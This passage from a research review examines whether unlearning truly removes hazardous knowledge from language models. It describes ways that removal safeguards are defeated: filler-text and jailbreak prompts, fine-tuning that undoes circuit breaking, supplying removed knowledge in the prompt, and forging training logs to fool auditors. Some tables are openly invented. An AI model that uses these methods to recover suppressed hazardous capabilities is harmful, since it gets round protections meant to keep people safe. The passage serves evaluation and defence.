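The clearest examples of elicitation come from post-hoc unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the finding that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from certain tokens connected with the target knowledge. Its recovery method, FocusOnKey, emphasises those tokens by changing only the prompt. It recovered about twice as much "unlearned" knowledge as an earlier method that samples answers at random. If the emphasised tokens don't give the answers away, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

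Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can also recover knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tests an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after unlearning with the post-hoc method ELM. The model answered 32.5% of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly, but 54.7% with Hindi filler. English filler raised accuracy to only 38.7%, and rewriting the questions as poems had almost no effect. Filler shouldn't teach a model any biology, so the gain must come mostly from knowledge that ELM had hidden. Perhaps the edit responded to how hazardous questions usually look, and the Hindi text disguised them.

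In the same work, prompting with five answered WMDP-Bio questions, separate from the test questions, did not bring back knowledge in models edited with RMU and ELM. The filler result shows that ELM had left some knowledge in place, so a model can still hold the facts even when a handful of examples doesn't bring them back.

The choice of examples also affects what a test can show. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) puts five answered questions from MMLU, the general academic test, before each question to encourage the model to answer. These mainly demonstrate the format. *RepSelect* (2026) takes 5 or 10 examples from the target domain and tests the model on other questions from it. Ten examples recovered slightly more than five after the older unlearning methods, but made no difference after RepSelect's own method. Part of that gain could come from learning how the questions are written,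 and a comparison with a data-filtered model would show how much.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models pretrained on filtered data and an unfiltered baseline by putting 16 answered questions that weren't in the test into the prompt. The filtered models did worse on hazardous biology than the baseline, but better than unfiltered models that had gone through circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining, and trains small adapters to make the hidden states of hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction while keeping those of harmless text the same. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, so its lower scores don't show that it removed more knowledge than filtering did.

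The filtered models' advantage over circuit-broken ones probably comes partly from test-taking shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. Seeing sixteen answered questions might teach a model this shortcut. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second format, with 1,076 questions, in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare the options. In that format the filtered models performed at about chance, and prompt attacks had less effect.

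Xu and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on a Yi-6B model that had gone through 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent. They also tried 4-bit quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values and can undo small edits.

| Attempt at recovery | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| None, original model | 78.90% |
| None, unlearned model | 0.00% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.00% |
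| Five examples from the forget set | 0.01% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak text before the prompt | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.21% |

Without the last row, this would look like complete removal. The same model recovered to 65.7% after fine-tuning on unrelated text, so the failure of the prompts is weak evidence of what its weights contained. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model so badly that it probably couldn't use any prompt. With a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure left Yi-6B at 19.6% on a commonsense test with five options per question, which is about chance, and at 0% on school mathematics problems.

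Xu and colleagues conclude that methods that make little or no change to the weights can't restore knowledge in such a collapsed model. That seems right, but the conclusion doesn't carry over to a model that still works well, which is the kind a developer would release. Their five examples also came from the forget set, so if accuracy had risen, it would have been hard to tell whether the examples had elicited the knowledge or supplied it.

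### Supplying what the weights lack

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal can't stop a model from using knowledge that a user puts back through the prompt. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their toy example, a cat is an animal with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops.

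Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, so these stay. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the removed material, the claim is that for some prompt

$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X)$$

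Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". In a more worrying example, the developer removes every use of the word "bomb" but leaves the model's knowledge of chemistry. The user describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model infers the rest from that knowledge.

This argument starts from perfect removal, so it isn't evidence that removal failed. A model that had never read about tigers would respond to the definition in the same way. The argument does challenge the assumption that a model without certain knowledge can't help with tasks that need it. Roland and colleagues say that restricting a model's capabilities gives stronger assurances against jailbreaks than steering its behaviour or classifying its outputs. That is plausible for a jailbreak that tries to elicit deleted virology, but deletion gives no such assurance when the user pastes the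 virology into the prompt.

How serious this is depends on how much knowledge the prompt has to supply. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger. But if deleting a virology module works, the model loses a large body of facts, and the user would have to find the relevant ones and fit them into the prompt. Someone who can do that may need little further help. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use without the model. The model might still save that person a lot of work by explaining a difficult paper or combining several, and neither argument shows how much this would help.

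How much the user must supply also depends on the breadth of the deleted domain. The bomb example works because the model retains the chemistry. If the chemistry were deleted as well, the user would have to supply much more, but the model would also lose its legitimate uses of chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues offer examples but no experiments. They exclude unlearning for privacy, where their argument would have little force because a user who types in someone's personal data already has it.

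O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions closed-book, with the question alone, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered baseline, so filtering hadn't removed their ability to read about biological threats.

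The questions were deliberately easy to answer from the abstract, so the result shows that filtered models can look up an answer. *UnUnlearning* makes the stronger claim that a model can combine a short definition with its remaining knowledge to derive something the prompt doesn't state. Questions that require combining two abstracts, or an abstract with general chemistry, would test that claim better.

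When O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, the models resisted using the abstract to answer correctly, even though it contained the answer. This makes sense because circuit breaking disrupts how the network processes hazardous text, including text in the prompt, while filtering affects only what the network has learned. The RMU pass at the end of REX might block in-context use for the same reason.

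But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. Fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplied the knowledge that the filter had kept out. An attacker who has downloaded the model can both fine-tune it and supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

Shumailov and colleagues recommend filtering the queries and responses instead. They accept that filters have limits, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Training the model to refuse also has a drawback, since an attacker can learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing. Filters, like other external safeguards, protect only hosted models.

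O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of dual-use material and withholding it from everybody else. If a model can use supplied knowledge, a company that keeps its weights private could then serve one filtered model to both groups. The database would do part of what a module does in GRAM, but the model would know only the dual-use material that the search found and would have to read it each time.

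Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as data filtering to knowledge supplied in the prompt, and they present SGTM as one layer of defence among several. They infer this vulnerability from the nature of the method and have not reported a test. The expectation is reasonable because SGTM trains the shared weights to handle general text with the module off, which should preserve the model's ability to read a passage and answer questions about it.

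### A test that would separate the two

No published study appears to have run an in-context test on a model after deleting its module. The test would take fairly little compute, because it requires no training beyond what these experiments already do.

A few-shot prompting test should use facts that give no clue to one another, as Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning test does. Some facts would serve as answered examples in the prompt and the rest as test questions. The tester would give identical prompts to the ablated model and to a data-filtered model of the same size, with 0, 4, 16 and 64 examples, and repeat each run with different examples. A separate run would put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

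The table shows how the results might look on four-option questions. All the figures are invented.

| Prompt | Data-filtered model | Ablated model, knowledge removed | Ablated model, knowledge hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| 16 examples about other facts | 34% | 33% | 52% |
| Passage containing the answer | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The two ablated models look the same until examples are added to the prompt. With 16 examples, the model with hidden knowledge scores 18 points higher than the data-filtered model, even though the prompt doesn't contain the answers. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of a score near 33% is about 1.5 points, so an 18-point gap would be much larger than sampling error.

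The tester should compare final scores, not gains. In this example, the ablated model without the knowledge gains 7 points and the data-filtered model gains 4, but the extra 3 points only make up for damage from the deletion. Adding more examples should also stop helping the data-filtered model once it has learned the format, because the examples never contain the tested facts.

The passage run can't detect leakage, because a model can copy the answer from the passage. It does check that the model can use a prompt at all, and the collapsed Yi-6B model would probably have failed that check. Replacing the answer in the passage with a false one would be a further check. A model that gives the false answer is relying on the prompt, while one that gives the true answer must have got it from its weights or guessed.

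For models too small to answer WMDP questions, the tester could use the loss on ordinary documents. By the 800th token of a virology paper, a model's predictions already draw on the 799 tokens before it. If the ablated model's loss were close to the data-filtered model's at the start of each paper but clearly lower towards the end, the text would be eliciting knowledge that the filtered model doesn't have. Both models would read the same paper, so the facts it supplies couldn't explain the difference.

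A result with no gap would be harder to interpret, because five examples also failed to recover knowledge from models edited with RMU and ELM. The tester should therefore include a post-hoc unlearned model, as in a relearning test, to check that the examples can recover hidden knowledge at all.

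## What would establish that removal happened

Relearning runs, probes and prompts can prove that some of the targeted knowledge remains after the module is deleted, but finding none doesn't prove that removal was complete. A good case for removal therefore has to include evidence about how the developer trained the model as well as how it behaves after deletion.

### The formal definition

Training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the text vary between runs, so one procedure applied to one dataset can produce many different models. Formal definitions of unlearning compare how likely each of these models is. Let $\Theta_r$ be a model trained on everything except the forget set, and $\Theta_u$ a model after unlearning. Exact unlearning, as *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) sets it out, requires the two to have the same probability distribution:

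$$\Pr[\Theta_u \in S] = \Pr[\Theta_r \in S] \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ of possible models}$$

A common approximate version allows a small gap:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[\Theta_u \in S]}{\Pr[\Theta_r \in S]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any result of any test on the finished model is at most about 11% more likely for one kind of model than for the other.

A developer usually has one unlearned model, but the definition concerns all the models that the procedure might have produced, and estimating their probabilities would take many training runs. Comparing weights directly doesn't help either, because swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the predictions. Testers therefore compare behaviour, but only on the inputs they think to try.

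The same work describes definitions based on retraining as generally not auditable. It proposes a criterion that an auditor can check from outputs alone, which is that the outputs are statistically independent of the removed information. Combined with a limit on lost performance, this criterion implies an approximate version of the original guarantee. The criterion may suit a record about one person better than a field like virology, where many correct answers also follow from biology that the developer wants to keep.

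*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that efficient post-hoc methods, which adjust only the finished model, can't match retraining because their result depends on the order of the model's training stages. A removable module avoids this particular problem because the developer decides during training what the forget text can change.

### Why final weights can't prove it

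Suppose someone asks a developer to remove a document, and the developer publishes the same model again, claiming to have retrained it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can disprove this claim from the weights, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

Different training examples can produce the same weights. For instance, a model with one weight that predicts $y$ as $wx$ and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$ has the gradient $(wx-y)x$. At $w=1$, the example $x=2$, $y=1$ and the example $x=1$, $y=-1$ both give a gradient of 2. Either one moves the weight to the same value, so you can't tell from the resulting weight which example the developer used.

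Large models train on batches, which makes such coincidences easier to find. If $\hat g$ is the average gradient of $b$ randomly drawn examples, $\mu$ is the average over the whole source, and $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single example's gradient, then

$$\Pr\left[\|\hat g - \mu\| \ge \varepsilon\right] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two large batches from one source therefore produce nearly the same update, and a developer can claim to have used one when it used the other. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and tested it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000, the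 forged and original weights were about $10^{-6}$ apart.

Forging can also defeat a training log that lists each batch and the weights before and after it. A verifier recomputes steps from the log and allows for small rounding differences between machines. The developer already has the true log, so they can replace the batches that contain the document and leave the logged weights unchanged. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a developer can only offer evidence of having run a suitable procedure.

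Others have found forging harder than this suggests. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding differences for several kinds of network, including transformers. Existing forgeries often left errors orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets a tight threshold would catch them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the volume of the set of examples able to imitate a given gradient within $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values describing an example and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 100, a tolerance ten times tighter shrinks the bound by a factor of $10^{50}$. They infer that a forger would need odd-looking data that an auditor could spot. Text consists of discrete tokens, though,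 so it isn't obvious how far a result about volumes applies to language models.

Forging is also less of a threat when the forget set is a whole domain. The argument from large batches depends on the real and substitute data coming from the same source. Virology papers and general web text have different average gradients, so larger batches would make a swap between them easier to notice. A forger could more easily hide a few virology papers among thousands of other documents.

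Forging matters most to people who object to the use of their data. People worried about weapons care about what the weights can do, regardless of how they were trained.

### What training records add

A developer can sometimes prove from the update rules that deleting a module removes the influence of the labelled forget text. That text can affect the shared weights by updating them directly, or by training the module, which then runs while other text updates the shared weights. If the rules block both routes, every change to the shared weights depends only on those weights and the retain text, so they end up exactly as they would have if the labelled forget text had been blank. Deleting the module then leaves a model that meets the exact definition. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call guarantees of this kind structural removal.

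SGTM doesn't meet this condition, because its unlabelled group trains the whole network with the module running. GRAM would meet it on correctly labelled text if $p_{as}$ and $p_{cr}$ were both zero, but its modules work better at higher settings. More fundamentally, absorption needs the module to run on unlabelled text while the shared weights are learning from it, and the proof holds only if that never happens. A strictly isolated system gives a guarantee about the labelled text but doesn't protect against hazardous text that the labels miss. SGTM provides some of that protection, but without the guarantee.

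To let others check the masks, a developer would have to record the documents in each batch, their labels, the weights that each batch could update, and enough of the weights and optimiser state to recompute the step. For GRAM, the developer would also have to record the method's random choices. An auditor could then recompute a random sample of steps. If the developer falsified 500 steps and the auditor checks 1% of all steps, the chance of checking at least one falsified step is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. With 50 falsified steps, it is 39%.

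The developer should publish a fingerprint of the labelled dataset and the masking rules before training starts, because an auditor can't rule out that a log written afterwards was forged. The fingerprint still wouldn't rule out a secret earlier run. Thudi and colleagues expect that cryptographic proofs of which data a computation used would help, but only alongside controls on where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops such proofs for unlearning and adds defences against two published forging methods.

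A log can record which documents updated the shared weights, but not whether those documents were labelled correctly. A document labelled "general" might, for example, include a paragraph explaining how a virus enters a cell. An auditor can estimate how often labels are wrong by reading a random sample, but finding no mistakes in $n$ documents only establishes, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about $3/n$. For 3,000 documents, that limit is 0.1%.

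For Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter models, a limit of 0.1% on mislabelled virology in the general text would allow 16 million tokens if all documents were the same length. That is 40% as much virology as the labelled set contains. Lowering the limit to 400,000 tokens would require reading 120,000 documents and finding no virology in them, and the readers would have to recognise material that the classifier had missed. Relearning tests are still necessary because they can detect what the shared weights learned from mislabelled text.

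### Controls for a relearning test

Without a reference model trained on filtered data, a tester can't tell whether fine-tuning is restoring leftover knowledge or teaching it from scratch. A model whose module was deleted may need much more fine-tuning to recover the knowledge than a model that went through RMU, and still have retained much of it.

The two models should also perform equally well on retain data when fine-tuning begins, which is why Shilov and colleagues used earlier checkpoints of the filtered models. Otherwise, slow relearning after the module is deleted could reflect a generally weaker model rather than successful removal, and fast relearning could reflect a stronger model rather than leakage.

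The tester needs to tune the learning rate separately for each model. Deleting a module changes the hidden states that reach later layers, so the ablated model may need a different rate from the filtered one. A rate too low for the ablated model would slow relearning and make it look as if removal had succeeded. An attacker would try several rates. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave each unlearning method it compared 27 tuning trials, because tuning can greatly improve even simple methods, and relearning attacks should be tuned as thoroughly.

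Test questions should cover facts that the fine-tuning text doesn't reveal, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments, so that the tester doesn't mistake new learning for recovery. The reference is still needed, because a model can guess some answers from related knowledge.

Testing with only one amount of fine-tuning text can hide a difference between the two models, because a small amount may not measurably improve either one and a large amount may erase an early advantage. The tester should use several amounts, spaced by factors of about four or ten, and report the whole curve.

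Repeating the experiment makes it less likely that chance variation will be mistaken for a leak or will hide one. Drawing a new fine-tuning sample takes little compute, but it doesn't show how much two filtered models would differ because of their starting weights. Measuring that difference requires more than one pretraining run for each kind of model. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues, in a related setting, that comparison with a single reference model isn't sufficient.

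Even with all these controls, the relearning test may be too weak to detect a small leak. The tester can check this by training extra models with a planted leak, in which a known share of the labelled forget documents, say 1% or 5%, updates the shared weights with the module off. If the test can't distinguish the 1% model from one without a planted leak, a clean result on the real model doesn't rule out a leak of that size.

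### An example of relearning cost

The ratio of two fine-tuning costs gives a simple summary. If $N(\ell)$ is the number of forget tokens a model needs to reach a forget loss of $\ell$, the relearning share is

$$\rho(\ell) = \frac{N_{\text{ablated}}(\ell)}{N_{\text{filtered}}(\ell)}$$

A share of 100% means the ablated model had no head start. The figures in the next table are invented. A model trained on all the data has a forget loss of 2.00, and the filtered and ablated models start well above 2.40.

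| Millions of forget tokens to reach a loss of | 2.40 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, fully trained | 6 | 24 | 80 |
| Filtered model, stopped early to match the ablated model's retain loss | 8 | 27 | 85 |
| Ablated model | 3 | 20 | 78 |
| Model after post-hoc unlearning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Ablated model's share of the fully trained filtered cost | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| Ablated model's share of the matched filtered cost | 38% | 74% | 92% |

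The ablated model needs half as much text as the filtered one to reach 2.40 but 98% as much to reach 2.00, so reporting only the second result would make removal look complete. The ablated model saves 2 to 4 million tokens at every target, which is a smaller fraction of a longer attack. The tester should therefore report the saving in tokens as well as the percentage.

Matching the retain loss makes the leak look larger because the ablated model is slightly weak in general, which slowed its relearning and hid part of its head start. The post-hoc row shows that the attack can expose hidden knowledge, since that model needs only 2% to 8% as much relearning as either filtered model.

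The table also has no margin of error. Suppose the tester trains three pairs of models and gets shares of 85%, 100% and 115% at one target. The average is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 137%. A test for a significant difference would find none, though the data are consistent with a leak that lets the attacker relearn with a third less training. If finding no significant difference counts as passing, a noisy experiment is more likely to pass than a careful one. A better approach is to choose a margin in advance, such as a share of at least 90%, and to claim removal only if the whole interval lies above it.

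### Problems with the reference and the loss

The filtered model has learned from whatever forget text its filter missed, so a model could match it and still know some of that material. The reference also depends on what the developer chooses to filter out. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of him they can find and still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about comics and spiders would take out far more than they intended. Similarly, a developer filtering out virology has to decide what to do with immunology and vaccine storage, and each choice produces a different reference. Comparing against models trained with a narrow filter and a broad one would show how much the verdict depends on that choice.

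An ablated model may also perform worse than the filtered one on the target data. Either absorption or damage could cause this. Post-hoc methods can overshoot too, as BLADE did on TOFU and one version of RMU did in Choi and colleagues' tests. For hazardous knowledge, the lower performance may be welcome if it persists after fine-tuning. For personal data, it can reveal what the developer removed, because a model that is unusually bad at one person's record stands out from a model that was never trained on it.

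The evidence for removal also depends on what is measured. Roland and colleagues define a capability as the ability to perform a type of task, but they measure it by loss. In a laboratory protocol of 1,000 tokens, ten tokens might give the crucial quantities and temperatures. A model that knows them might give each a probability of 0.5, and one that doesn't might give each about 0.025. The loss on each of those ten tokens then differs by about 3, but if the models predict the other tokens equally well, the average over the document differs by only about 0.03. Two models can therefore have nearly equal losses when only one of them could help somebody follow the protocol.

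Question-answering benchmarks such as WMDP come closer to measuring usable knowledge, and the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were large enough to be evaluated on them. A removal experiment at that size could measure recall of independent facts, performance on multi-step problems, and loss, and check whether the three agree.

### Testing the metrics

Researchers can also test the measurements on models whose training history they know. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics this way, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's facts about invented authors. They trained 30 models on the facts, presented in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar text without them. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so random guessing would give 0.5.

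They then measured robustness on models that had gone through unlearning and that the metric had judged to have forgotten the facts. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can't teach a model anything, so if the metric's score rises afterwards, it had overlooked something. For relearning, they compared the gain of a model that had never seen the facts with the gain of the unlearned model, after the same fine-tuning:

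$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the model without the facts}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\ 1\right)$$

If the first model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, $R$ is 0.4, which suggests that the unlearned model still had some of the facts. The table gives results for six of the metrics.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
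| Extraction strength (how little of a text the model needs before it recites the rest) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Word overlap with the right answer (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Guessing from the loss whether the model trained on a text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

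Extraction strength did best overall, but a model that passes it may still relearn suspiciously fast. Of these metrics, the probability of the right answer is closest to the forget loss. It scored 0.82, which means it ranks a model with the facts below one without them almost one time in five. This is a reason not to rely on forget loss alone, although the SGTM and GRAM experiments measure forget loss over whole documents and either calibrate it or compare it with a reference.

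The facts in this test came from fine-tuning, not pretraining, and none of the models had a removable module. Dorna and colleagues also found that unlearning methods rank very differently depending on how their scores are combined. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of check to models that process images as well as text. A similar collection of models with planted leaks of known size would show which tests work for deleted modules.

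### Objections to unlearning as a goal

Bogen and colleagues doubt that successful removal would achieve what people want from it. They distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing unwanted outputs, and argue that neither guarantees the other. A developer can retrain without a particular paper on designing viruses, but general knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is spread over more documents than anyone can list. They cite CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, which could still generate him because some of its licensed training images were personal photographs in which he appears. They add that controlling a model doesn't control what people do with harmless-looking outputs.

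Some of this criticism applies less to removable modules. Bogen and colleagues say that nobody can cleanly find and delete a specific piece of information in a trained model's parameters. That is true of ordinary training, but with strict isolation a developer knows which weights the labelled text could have changed. The rest of the criticism still holds, because isolation depends on labels, the remaining text may teach part of the domain, and a user can supply more in the prompt. A model that matches a filtered one may therefore still be unsafe to release, and relearning tests can't settle whether it is safe.

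Bogen and colleagues still expect unlearning to bring limited benefits, and they advise policymakers to judge developers by whether they make reasonable best efforts. Roland and colleagues' aim of giving different users different capabilities fits that standard better than a promise that nobody can ever misuse the model. The vocabulary is also in dispute. The full title of *Position* (2026) calls the term "machine unlearning" overused for language models, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes splitting the idea in two.
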